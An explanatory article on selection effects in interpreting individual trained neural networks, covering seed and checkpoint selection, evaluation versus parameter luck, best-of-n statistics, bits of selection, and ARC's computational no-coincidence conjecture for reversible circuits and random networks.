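# Selection effects in interpreting individual trained neural network models

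## Why one trained network may be an unusual one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training searches through possible settings of those numbers and keeps one. If the resulting network behaves oddly, there are two broad possibilities: training built a mechanism that produces the odd behaviour, or the search went through so many settings that it ended on a strange one by chance. The second possibility is a selection effect. It matters most to researchers trying to explain the behaviour of a single trained network, because the two can look the same until someone runs the right check.

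### Architecture, parameters and training

A network's architecture is its fixed structure, which includes how many layers it has, how wide they are, and how they connect. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine which function that structure computes. *Competing with sampling*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group working on the theory of AI alignment, uses M for the architecture, θ for the parameters, and M_θ for the resulting function. Two networks with the same M can behave quite differently because their θ differ.

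The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, starts from random parameters and adjusts them over thousands or millions of steps. At each step, the training program runs the network on a small random batch of examples, computes a loss (a number that is higher the worse the outputs are), and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. Chance enters through the starting parameters and the order of the data. A single number, the seed, determines both by initializing the random number generator, so ARC treats training as an algorithm T that turns a seed s into parameters θ = T(s). According to *Reproducibility*, a documentation page for the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, identical seeds can still give different results on another release, platform or kind of processor.

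Nobody chooses a model's individual parameters. People specify how a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what a model has learned by studying its internal computations and using them to explain its behaviour. A typical result is a circuit, a small set of components that together do some task. In language models, the components are often attention heads, which let the computation at one word use information from other words.

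### Where a search keeps one candidate

A candidate here is any parameter setting that a search could have kept. Selection means keeping one candidate because of how it scored or behaved, and it happens at several points between choosing an architecture and publishing an explanation.

- Gradient steps. Each step trades the current setting for a neighbouring one that should do better on the batch. This is a directed search and quite unlike drawing settings from a hat; ARC describes it as gradually building up structure in θ.
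- Restarts. A team can train the same architecture from several seeds and keep the best run. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one small image classifier from 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a worst run of 89.01% and a best of 90.83%, a gap that computer-vision researchers would widely accept as a real improvement.
- Checkpoints. Training programs save copies of the network along the way, and someone picks which copy to use. The choice can change what there is to explain. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), the smallest circuit that sufficed for a task in one language model went from two heads to three and back to two over the second half of training.
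- Hyperparameter sweeps. Hyperparameters are settings of the training procedure, such as the size of each nudge. Trying many of them is also a way of trying many random runs, even when the changes themselves do nothing. Picard suspects that ordinary trial and error amounts to an implicit scan of seeds, and that peer review extends the scan across competing teams by favouring the best numbers.
- The choice of which network to study. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, picked a Minecraft-playing agent called VPT because it was among the largest and most capable agents that were openly available. That is a sensible reason, and it is still selection on behaviour.

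Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most circuit analysis looks at a single model, and often a single checkpoint. A circuit found this way may or may not exist in the same design trained from another seed. Studying more of the released models only partly helps. Trott (2025) notes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that which models exist depends on research and commercial interests, so researchers don't have a representative sample of the possible ones.

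The tools used to interpret a network can add another selection effect. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that splits a model's internal activity into features, ideally ones a person can understand, and its training also depends on a random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained such autoencoders on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30% of them were shared across seeds. A researcher who trains one autoencoder and reports its most striking features is therefore also making a selection, regardless of how the model itself was trained or chosen.

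### What the architecture suggests

A behaviour is unusual only relative to some expectation. The baseline estimate is the behaviour one would expect from the architecture and any structure already identified, treating everything else as random. If a network answers yes or no and nothing known favours either answer, the baseline is yes on half of the inputs. Similarly, ARC's *AlgZoo* gives an estimated accuracy of 10%, before any analysis, for a model that must choose between ten numbers. ARC rightly calls this estimate very crude, but it gives later analysis a starting point to improve on.

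A baseline also needs a spread, because in some architectures a typical network is far from the average. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, passed photographs of dogs and cats through untrained networks of two designs. In the first design, a typical random network labelled about half of the photographs "dog". In the second, which used units that output zero for any negative input and pooling layers that pass on only the largest value in each patch, a typical random network put nearly all the photographs in one class. The favoured class depended on the draw of weights, so the average share labelled "dog" over many draws is still one half.

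Once the weights are fixed, the value of each of the two output units scatters around a centre as the photographs change, and the network picks the unit with the larger value. In the second design, the two centres tend to be far apart compared with the scatter, so the network picks the same unit almost every time. An untrained network that labels 98% of photographs "dog" is therefore ordinary in the second design but would be remarkable in the first, although the baseline is 50% for both. How unusual a network is depends on how much its behaviour differs from that of networks with other weights on the same data.

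### Three causes of a departure

In a small example from ARC, a yes/no circuit takes 100 input bits. A simple estimate that treats the circuit's parts as independent gives 0.5 as the share of yes answers, while the observed share is 0.49.

Suppose the evidence for 0.49 is that a researcher tried 1,000 random inputs and counted 490 yeses. If the true share were one half, such counts would scatter around 500 with a standard deviation of about 16, so 490 is well within the normal range. This is evaluation luck, because the departure from one half comes from the inputs the researcher happened to test. Testing another 1,000 inputs would most likely bring the share back towards 0.5 without retraining the network. ARC estimates that detecting a true gap of this size takes about 10,000 samples, where the standard deviation of the count is 50 and the gap is 100.

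Jucys and colleagues ran into a similar problem with the VPT agent. They gave it enough logs at the start of a game to make a crafting table, the natural next step in its task. In the first game, the agent picked up the logs, dropped them and went off to chop trees. When the researchers tried to reproduce this, they needed more than 500 games to see it again. In most of the others, the agent used the logs. Anyone who based a theory of the agent's planning on the first game would have mistaken a rare event for typical behavior.

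Now suppose the departure persists, and the circuit outputs yes on 490,000 of a million fresh inputs, which is 20 standard deviations below half. The choice of inputs no longer explains it. ARC suggests that perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output. There are then only 1,024 different cases, and the circuit outputs yes on about 502 of them, or 49%. If each case were a coin flip, the count would have a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 16, so 502 is again quite ordinary. This is parameter luck, meaning that the share over all inputs is 0.49 only because these parameters happen to produce those 1,024 outputs.

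Retraining with a new seed generally removes parameter luck, but testing the same network on new inputs does not, because those inputs fall into the same 1,024 cases. One retrained network might output yes for 520 cases and the next for 507. Over many seeds, the average would settle near half the cases, provided nothing in the training favours either answer.

The example does contain some structure, because 90 of the bits have no effect. If the circuit had flipped a separate coin for each of its 2^100 possible inputs, the share of yeses would match one half to about fifteen decimal places. A gap of one percentage point is possible because only ten bits count. This doesn't explain why there are more noes than yeses, and there is no further explanation to find.

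In a different example, the departure comes wholly from structure. A network follows an evenly balanced rule, except that a separate part of it forces a no whenever six particular bits are all 1. That happens on one input in 64, and half of those inputs would otherwise have received a yes, so the share of yeses is 1/2 − 1/128, or about 0.492. This veto can be described in one sentence, and anyone who knows about it would expect the departure. ARC's illustration is a circuit that outputs yes when (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃) both hold. Treating the two brackets as independent gives a share of 1/16, but the true share is 1/8 because both brackets use x₂.

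The veto keeps the share at 0.492 on fresh inputs. Unlike luck, it also implies that the share returns to exactly one half when inputs whose six bits are all 1 are excluded. The departure from one half should reappear on retraining if the training data reward a veto and the training method reliably finds it.

That last condition matters because structure can differ between seeds. *Same behavior, different mechanism* examines five language models that differ only in seed. On a task of picking the right name to complete a sentence, some models needed two attention heads and others three to reach the same threshold of 0.95. Trott looked for heads that attend to the preceding word in models of four sizes, with nine seeds per size. These heads appeared at nearly the same point in training in every seed, after roughly a thousand steps, but their location varied. In the smallest models, they tended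 to appear in the third layer for some seeds and the fourth for others. So if a behaviour fails to recur after retraining, it may have been due to luck, or it may depend on a mechanism that only some runs develop.

An unusual property that recurs after retraining can also mislead if the retraining repeats the selection. Someone who trains 1,000 of the ten-bit networks, keeps the one with the fewest yeses, and repeats the process will get a second network with unusually few yeses, even though nothing structural links the two. The informative test is to train new networks and look at all of them.

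In practice, the causes combine. Picard scored every seed on the same images, so the best of the 10,000 runs may have come first partly because it performs better on images in general and partly because those particular images suited it. Readers can't tell from the published range how much each cause contributed.

### What this means for someone explaining a network

A researcher who has seen the ten-bit network's answers on 512 of the 1,024 cases may want to know why it leans towards no. An obvious approach is to check pairs of bits. Ten bits make 45 pairs, and each pair has four settings, which gives 180 patterns. Each pattern covers about 128 of the cases seen so far, with 64 yeses expected and a standard deviation of about 6. The most lopsided of the 180 will typically fall about 15 yeses short. The researcher can then report that the network tends to answer no when, for example, bit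 3 is on and bit 7 is off. This is accurate for the cases examined, but it is no use for predicting the other 512, where the same pattern will show about the usual number of yeses, or the answers of a network trained from the next seed.

In the same situation, ARC uses the 512 known answers and counts the remaining cases as evenly split. An overview of the group's research by one of its members generalises this into the rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, which ARC uses as a working definition of "mechanistic". The veto can support a prediction about unseen inputs because something in the parameters produces it, but the pattern in bits 3 and 7 has no such basis.

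Something similar happened in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a study of attention heads in language models. As a control, the study switched off randomly drawn heads in Pythia 1B. This was expected to have little effect, but the measured rate rose from a baseline of 4.05% to 36.05%. Further experiments looked for particular heads that might be responsible. None reproduced an effect of that size, and excluding the suspected heads from the draw did not eliminate it. Eight new random draws then averaged 8.02%, with a maximum of 28.30%, so the original result was mostly due to chance. The unusual result came from a choice of heads rather than a setting of parameters, but it led to the same wasted search for a cause. On a second model, OLMo 1B, the original draw was in the middle of the range, so a single draw was representative there.

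Biderman and colleagues propose testing whether an explanation describes a real mechanism by checking whether it predicts behaviour beyond the examples that suggested it, including on inputs altered so that the mechanism still applies but competing shortcuts fail. They also observe that averaging over seeds implicitly treats the differences between them as noise. That suits a question about a design in general, but it is less obviously right for someone responsible for one particular network, because a mechanism found in only one seed in ten still operates in the network that has it.

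One can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real mechanism as luck. The ARC overview holds that when a network lies many standard deviations from an estimate that works for random networks, the gap must have a structural reason. How many standard deviations should count as "many" depends on how many candidates the search went through before keeping this one.

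## How far a search can push behaviour by chance

A single trained network has about a 1 in 740 chance of scoring at least three standard deviations above the baseline, but the best of 1,000 networks will on average score slightly higher than that. The expected best of N is the average value of the largest of N independent draws. For a normal distribution, it lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean when N is 10, 2.51 when N is 100, 3.24 when N is 1,000 and 4.86 when N is a million. Chen and Tyler (1999) approximate these values to within about 0.02 by using the point that a single draw falls below with probability 0.5264^(1/N).

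The expected best score grows slowly with the number of candidates. If scores are normally distributed, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises it by only 1.6 standard deviations. Real scores need not follow a normal distribution. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compares ways of estimating the expected maximum for language-processing experiments, where researchers use it to report how performance depends on the number of tuning runs.

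### The best of many test scores

Suppose 100 networks each classify 94% of all possible inputs correctly, and each is tested on its own 10,000 random examples. The number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.94 × 0.06), or about 24, which is 0.24 percentage points. The table in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 100 samples as 5.015 standard deviations, or 1.2 points here. The best network should therefore score about 0.6 points above 94%, at 94.6%, and the worst about 93.4%, although all 100 are equally good.

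On a fresh set of examples, the winner should score about 94.0%, which is its true accuracy. This drop is regression to the mean, not a change in the network. The first score was higher because those examples happened to suit the network, and that luck does not carry over to new ones.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same problem for people who choose between projects or investments. Even if each estimate is right on average, someone who always picks the highest one should expect disappointment. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The winner's score is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate, but its true value is no higher. So the winner's overestimate is at least as large as the error in the truly best candidate's score, and that error averages zero.

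The overestimate is largest when the candidates are equally good. With three equal candidates, it averages 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, and if they are three apart, to 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper gave 0.22 for a separation of one, which made the overestimate seem to shrink much faster than it does.

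Testing every network on the same examples also reduces the overestimate, because an easy test set raises all the scores together. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good alternatives. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, which is the same for both. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen estimate is too high by half that amount on average. If the errors always agree, the average overestimate is zero.

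*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) gives an upper bound of √(2 ln K) standard deviations on the expected overestimate for K independent candidates with normal scores. For 100 networks the bound is 3.03, compared with an expected value of 2.51. The paper also shows that the bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test examples, so testing on 40,000 examples instead of 10,000 would cut the 0.6 points to 0.3.

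In practice, networks differ somewhat in true accuracy, so part of the top scorer's lead over the average is real. Suppose the true accuracies vary around 94% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, the same as the test noise. The scores then have a standard deviation of 0.34 points, and the best of 100 networks should score about 94.8%. On fresh examples, it should score about 94.4%, because half of its lead was noise.

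Smith and Winkler propose making this adjustment before choosing, by combining each estimate with a prior distribution for the true values. Ben-Haim objects that it's unclear where the prior should come from. This is a serious problem for someone choosing between three projects, but less so for someone with 100 networks, because any spread in the scores beyond what test noise would produce is evidence about how much the networks differ. Tweedie's formula, which de la Pena and colleagues discuss, uses the distribution of all the scores to pull each one towards the centre.

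### The best of many random tables

For parameter luck, the arithmetic is the same but a retest doesn't help. The ten-bit circuit described earlier acts as a random table of 1,024 yes/no entries. Its share of yeses has a standard deviation of √(0.25/1,024) = 1/64, or 1.56 percentage points, so 49% was ordinary. The highest share among 1,000 such tables should be about 50 + 3.24 × 1.56 = 55.1%, and among a million about 57.6%, or 590 of the 1,024 entries.

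If the search counts all 1,024 entries, its score is not an overestimate, because the winning table does contain 57.6% yeses. If the search can score only half of the entries, evaluation luck and parameter luck combine. The best of a million tables should then have about 60.7% yeses on the 512 scored entries, about 50% on the others, and 55.4% overall. Checking the whole table therefore halves the apparent lead over 50%, and the remaining lead lasts as long as the parameters are unchanged.

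The probability that a single random table has 590 or more yeses is about 1 in 1.6 million. In base-2 logarithms, this is a coincidence of 20.6 bits, about as unlikely as tossing 20 or 21 heads in a row. A search through a million tables supplies log₂(1,000,000) = 19.9 bits of selection, which nearly offsets the coincidence, and would find at least one such table a little under half the time. The result therefore needs no structure to explain it, even though 57.6% is almost five standard deviations from the baseline.

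The same table would deserve a closer look if it came from a search through only 1,000 candidates. Such a search supplies 10 bits, which leaves more than 10 bits of coincidence, and it would turn up a table this extreme about once in 1,600 attempts. Either the search was larger than its record suggests or something favours yes. The count of candidates doesn't have to be exact for this comparison, because forgetting half of them changes the total by only one bit. (Surprise accounting extends the same subtraction to whole explanations.)

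### A circuit that no search could find by chance

Suppose that a circuit with a separate coin flip for each of its 2^100 possible inputs, as imagined earlier, outputs yes on 49% of them. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely this is. For n independent yes/no outputs that each have an even chance, the probability that the share of yeses falls short of one half by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Here n is about 1.27 × 10^30 and ε is 0.01, so the exponent is about −2.5 × 10^26, which makes this a coincidence of at least about 3.7 × 10^26 bits.

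Even a search through every possible setting of the weights would almost certainly not find a coincidence of that size. If the weights take up B bits of storage, there are at most 2^B settings, so the probability that at least one of them gives a share of 49% or lower is at most 2^B times the probability for a single setting. This bound only adds up probabilities, so it holds even when the settings resemble one another. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each has a B of 1.6 × 10^13, which would have to be more than 20 trillion times larger for such a coincidence to become likely. An exhaustive search of this model could plausibly find a departure from one half of at most about two parts in a billion.

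This calculation supports ARC's claim that a 49% average on such a circuit could not have happened by chance. The claim holds even for a search over every possible setting of the weights, so the assumption to reject is that the circuit behaves randomly on all of its inputs.

The gap a search can produce by chance depends on how many separate random outcomes are averaged, which is why a table with 1,024 entries differs from one with 2^100. By Hoeffding's inequality, a gap of one percentage point requires at least one bit of selection for roughly every 3,500 entries. A search through a million candidates therefore can't be expected to produce such a gap in a random table with more than about 69,000 entries.

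### Measuring selection in bits

Bits of selection measure how strongly a search narrowed the candidates. Choosing among N independent draws gives at most log₂ N bits. If a single draw has some property with probability p, the probability that at least one of the N draws has it is at most Np, so no rule for choosing among them can make the property more than N times as likely.

The ceiling describes the strongest effect that choosing among N draws can have on any property. A measure of the average effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the search's choice and a random draw. For each possible outcome, take the logarithm of how much more likely the search makes it, then average this over the outcomes that the search produces. For a search that keeps the best of N, the result is ln N − (N−1)/N in natural units, called nats. It follows from a few steps:

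1. Replace each candidate's score by u, the fraction of all possible candidates that score below it. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, with density 1.
2. All N draws fall below a given u with probability u^N, so the winner's u has density N·u^(N−1).
3. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is ln N + (N−1) ln u.
4. For the winner, u^N is itself uniform between 0 and 1. The logarithm of a uniform variable averages −1, so ln u averages −1/N.
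5. Averaging the expression in step 3 therefore gives ln N − (N−1)/N.

For a million candidates, the divergence is 12.8 nats, or 18.5 bits, below the ceiling of 19.9 bits. The formula is familiar from work on language models, where a program samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. After a few draws, the program almost certainly keeps the better answer. Further draws can't raise the divergence above one bit, because selecting one of two equally likely answers accounts for only one bit. The formula is nearly exact when the program is unlikely to draw the same answer twice.

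*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives conditions for equality: the draws are independent, no two candidates share a score, and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. The random tables don't quite meet these conditions because only 1,025 counts of yeses are possible, so ties are common. The true divergence for a million tables is therefore slightly below 18.5 bits.

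Mroueh also proves that the divergence limits how far any selection method can move the average score. If the scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the shift is at most σ√(2D), where D is the divergence in nats. For 12.8 nats, the limit is 5.06 standard deviations. Keeping the best of a million tables achieves 4.86, so no other method with the same divergence could do much better.

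| Candidates searched | Ceiling on selection (bits) | Divergence formula (bits) | Expected best (standard deviations above the mean) | Expected share of yeses in the best 1,024-entry table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.54 | 52.4% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 2.51 | 53.9% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 3.24 | 55.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 18.5 | 4.86 | 57.6% |

The last column applies to a search that selected for yeses, but researchers often study a behaviour that played no part in the choice of network. If a team keeps the most accurate of a million networks and accuracy is unrelated to the share of yeses, that network's share of yeses is a random draw centred on 50%. If the correlation is 0.3, the expected shift is 0.3 × 4.86, or about 1.5 standard deviations, which gives 52.3%. The bits of selection therefore put an upper limit on parameter luck, and the actual amount may be much smaller.

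### Why the steps of gradient descent don't give the count

A team that keeps the best of several complete training runs can count its candidates. Picard's scan of 10,000 seeds added at most 13.3 bits of selection to whatever occurs within an ordinary run. The baseline for this count is a network trained from a random seed, and the count requires a record of the discarded runs.

Gradient descent doesn't draw independent candidates, so there is no count of them within a run. Counting steps instead can give a figure that is too high or too low. For example, a run of 100,000 steps passes through 100,000 parameter settings, and the base-2 logarithm of that number gives 16.6 bits.

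Treating each setting as an independent draw can overstate how far a search pushes behaviour by chance, because neighbouring settings give nearly the same results. If the scores of 1,000 settings all have a correlation of 0.99 with one another, the expected best is only 0.32 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.56 for the better of two independent draws. If the steps between settings are too small to change any answer, searching even a million of them does not select on the answers.

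The figure can also be far too low, because a gradient gives a direction for every parameter at once. For example, a table might have 1,024 adjustable numbers and output "yes" for each one that is positive. The numbers start at random, with either sign equally likely, and the loss rewards "yes" outputs. The gradient then pushes every number upwards, and a single large enough step makes them all positive. A random draw would do this with probability 2^−1,024, so one step has supplied 1,024 bits of selection. A table that always outputs "yes" is easy to describe, so this outcome counts as structure, not luck. With a different loss, however, one step could just as easily fit an arbitrary list of 1,024 answers, and there might be no description shorter than the list.

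The number of bits in the weights still limits how much selection training can supply. B bits can distinguish at most 2^B settings, so no training method can supply more than B bits of selection relative to a uniform draw from those settings. ARC allows for selection on this scale in a variant of its theory where an explanation can't simply assert that the parameters are unlucky. To offset the selection pressure, the variant multiplies the estimating algorithm's running time by the size of the parameters, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice.

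For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the bound is 16 billion bits. This is low enough to rule out luck for the circuit that behaves randomly on 2^100 inputs, but not for the 1,024-entry table, where 1,024 bits are enough to fix every answer. For a gap of one percentage point, this bound and Hoeffding's inequality together can't rule out luck in a random table of up to about 55 trillion entries, which covers every behaviour that depends on 45 or fewer input bits. The actual selection during training may have been far smaller than 16 billion bits, but the number of steps isn't enough to work out how much smaller.

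## When a coincidence calls for an explanation

A calculation showing that a result is too unlikely to be luck doesn't establish that the result has a reason anyone could write down. ARC's hope of explaining trained networks depends on the separate claim that such a reason exists.

### The no-coincidence principle

Mathematicians similarly assume that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Timothy Gowers (2023) calls this the no-coincidence principle.

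One of Gowers's examples is π. Nobody has proved that each digit appears a tenth of the time in the long run, or even ruled out that all the digits are 0 or 1 from some point on. Mathematicians are still confident that it does, because a lasting bias would need a reason, and almost all the reasons Gowers can imagine would have produced a clear bias within the first million digits. If 11% of those digits had been 3s, the count would have been 33 standard deviations too high, and people would have looked for the cause.

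Some coincidences need no explanation. Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2^1200, added them to 1,000,000 and got 1,006,441, which turned out to be prime. About 7% of numbers that size are prime, and events with a 7% chance happen often enough that this one can be put down to luck. By contrast, e^(π√163) is within a million-millionth of a whole number, and there is a reason for this in number theory. The expression expands into a series whose first two terms are whole numbers and whose other terms are extremely small.

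An explanation for a pattern can fall short of a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a good informal account of why, but they can prove the pattern only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

The principle itself has no proof either. Gowers bases it on mathematical experience, and Zeilberger's *Opinion 90* describes it as an unprovable belief that most mathematicians take for granted. Gowers also limits it to sufficiently natural statements, which makes it hard to apply to a trained network. In his account, a statement is less natural the more it relies on particular constants, and a full description of a network includes every weight.

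### Counting bits instead of judging naturalness

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, proposes using the complexity of a statement, rather than mathematical taste, to judge when a coincidence calls for an explanation. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each should happen 1% of the time, about 10 of them should happen, and those need no explanation. A coincidence found using n bits of selection needs an explanation when its probability is far below 2^−n.

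This rule gives the expected result for both of Gowers's numbers. Suppose someone found e^(π√163) by trying e^(π√k) for every whole number k up to 1,000, which is 10 bits of selection. The chance that a given number falls this close to a whole number is about 1.5 in a trillion, a coincidence of 39 bits. The search leaves 29 bits unaccounted for, so one should expect a reason. The prime 1,006,441 is a coincidence of less than 4 bits, and Gowers's recipe for it contained more than 4 bits of arbitrary choices, such as which power of two to use and where to start reading the digits, so it doesn't call for an explanation.

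This standard can be hard to meet for a network, because without a record of the search, the only certain limit on n is the number of bits in the weights.

### The conjecture about circuits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has turned the principle into a mathematical conjecture. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), states it informally as the claim that if a circuit behaves surprisingly, a short deductive argument explains why. Neyman gave the formal version in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (February 2025).

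The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so that one could run the whole circuit backwards. Each circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has the property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The estimate of how often this happens by chance has four steps:

1. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros.
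2. If the circuit acts like a random shuffling of all the strings of 3n bits, each of those inputs has a chance of about 2^−n of giving an output that ends in n zeros.
3. One would therefore expect 2^(2n) × 2^−n = 2^n such cases.
4. The probability of having none at all is about (1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)), which is close to e^(−2^n).

When n is 20, this is a coincidence of about 1.5 million bits. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate acts on three wires and is equally likely to be any of the 40,320 reversible three-bit gates. Specifying one such circuit with n = 20 takes at most about 231,000 bits, so even a search through all of them would have less than a 1 in 2^1,000,000 probability of finding P by chance.

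The conjecture deals with selection by using a property P so unlikely that no circuit at all should have it by chance. If P were merely unlikely in one random circuit, a large enough search could find a circuit that has it by chance, and there would be nothing to explain. The argument needs n to be fairly large. At n = 10, P's improbability is only about 1,500 bits, while specifying a circuit can take up to 26,000.

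Some circuits do have P, however. One that flips every bit turns an ending of zeros into an ending of ones, so it has P for an obvious reason. ARC conjectures that every circuit with P has some structure behind it and that a short string can point this structure out. More precisely, there should be an algorithm V, the verifier, that reads a circuit and an advice string π (unrelated to the number) and either accepts or rejects. Its running time must be polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. It must also meet two conditions:

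- For every circuit that has P, there is an advice string of polynomial length that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

V can accept a circuit without proving that it has P. Consider a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. The first n bits no longer matter, so there are only 2^n separate chances of an output ending in zeros, each with probability 2^−n. The chance of P rises from e^(−2^n) to 1/e, or about 37%. V has to accept the circuits of this type that have P, and ARC thinks the untouched bits should be enough for V to accept them, although most circuits of this type don't have P. In the ten-bit circuit discussed earlier, the structure also made a lucky outcome possible without guaranteeing it.

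The conjecture allows V to be wrong about 1% of random circuits. If V had to be right about all of them, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC doesn't believe. NP = coNP means, roughly, that for any problem where a short certificate can show that a solution exists, a short certificate can also show when none exists. Hilton explains that the 1% allowance lets V flag a circuit for any sign that it isn't random, such as unusual proportions of the different gates.

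The exact percentage is somewhat arbitrary. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that an extra assumption would strengthen the conjecture. Hilton finds a strengthened version plausible but doesn't see why the extra assumption should be true.

### Why two earlier versions failed

ARC first considered circuits that take n bits and give a single yes or no, and the coincidence was a circuit that always answers yes. This failed for two reasons. Random circuits of the ordinary, irreversible kind don't behave like random functions, and in some natural distributions most deep circuits give the same answer to every input, so a circuit that always answers yes is unremarkable. The verifier also didn't need any advice, because it could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every answer was yes.

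The second version used circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits, and the coincidence was that the output is never all zeros. Sampling no longer works, because a circuit that does produce all zeros may do so on too few inputs for a verifier to find one. The other problem remained, since these were still ordinary random circuits. ARC then moved to random reversible circuits because researchers believe that, once deep enough, they are hard to distinguish from random permutations.

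A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* pointed out that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1, always turns all zeros into all zeros. Such a circuit can never have P, so the conjecture would be trivially true if circuits used only these gates. Drawing from all 40,320 reversible three-bit gates avoids this.

Before working on circuits, ARC tried the idea on random graphs with three groups of n points, where the coincidence was an excess of triangles. It set the threshold so high that none of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs should reach it by chance if the triangle counts followed a normal distribution. The principle is provably true in this setting, and a verifier can run in time proportional to the length of its input. Hilton considers the result a useful exercise but says the setting was too simple to be interesting.

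### Random neural networks as a baseline

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks, but random networks have the same problem as ordinary random circuits. In many designs, they give nearly the same output for every input, like the untrained image classifiers that put almost every photograph in one class.

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) shows that whether a random network's outputs for different inputs are correlated depends on its activation function σ. This is the simple nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. In a wide, deep random network, the outputs are nearly independent if σ averages zero over normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and stay correlated otherwise.

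The function tanh meets this condition. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, does not, because its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Subtracting that amount from ReLU makes it meet the condition.

Their proof follows the correlation between a network's values for two different inputs as it changes from layer to layer:

1. Scale the inputs and the random weights so that the values entering the units have a variance of 1 at every layer.
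2. In a very wide network, the correlation k at one layer then determines the correlation f(k) at the next. Writing σ in terms of Hermite polynomials, a family suited to normal distributions, turns f(k) into a power series in k with no negative coefficients.
3. The constant term of this series, f(0), is the square of σ's average divided by the average of σ². It is zero exactly when σ averages zero.
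4. If f(0) is zero, uncorrelated values stay uncorrelated, and any other starting correlation strictly between −1 and 1 shrinks towards zero exponentially fast with depth. If f(0) is positive, the correlation settles at some positive value instead.

With ReLU, two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5 have correlations of 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 after the next three layers, and the correlation approaches 1 as depth increases. With the shifted ReLU, it falls from 0.5 to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and approaches 0.

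These networks are a usable baseline because their outputs are nearly independent. A researcher can therefore estimate how rare a behaviour is in a random network by multiplying probabilities, as in the estimate for P. In a deep ReLU network, by contrast, the outputs are so similar that "always yes" may be common.

The result relies on an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width, and it may require the network to be exponentially wider than it is deep. At more practical widths, Dunbar and Aaronson show only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, whereas for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small.

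They also state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks, where the coincidence is that no input makes all n outputs negative. Their version uses n-bit inputs, so there are 2^n inputs, each with a chance of about 2^−n of making all the outputs negative. About 37% of random networks would then have the property by luck, which is too many for the 99% condition. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment*, the write-up of a talk from October 2025, uses 2n-bit inputs, which brings the estimate back to e^(−2^n).

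Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the neural-network conjecture is true, but in the talk Aaronson is sceptical. He suspects that a network with such a property might typically have it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason", which no short advice string would reveal.

### Truths that have no short reason

A commenter on ARC's post objected more generally that the informal principle is almost certainly false. Some patterns in mathematics hold for an extremely long time before they break. The commenter cited Skewes's number, which comes from a pattern in the primes that holds for every number anyone has checked but eventually fails. Other statements are true but need extremely long proofs, as Gödel showed. The commenter argued that it would be strange if such patterns and such long proofs never occurred together.

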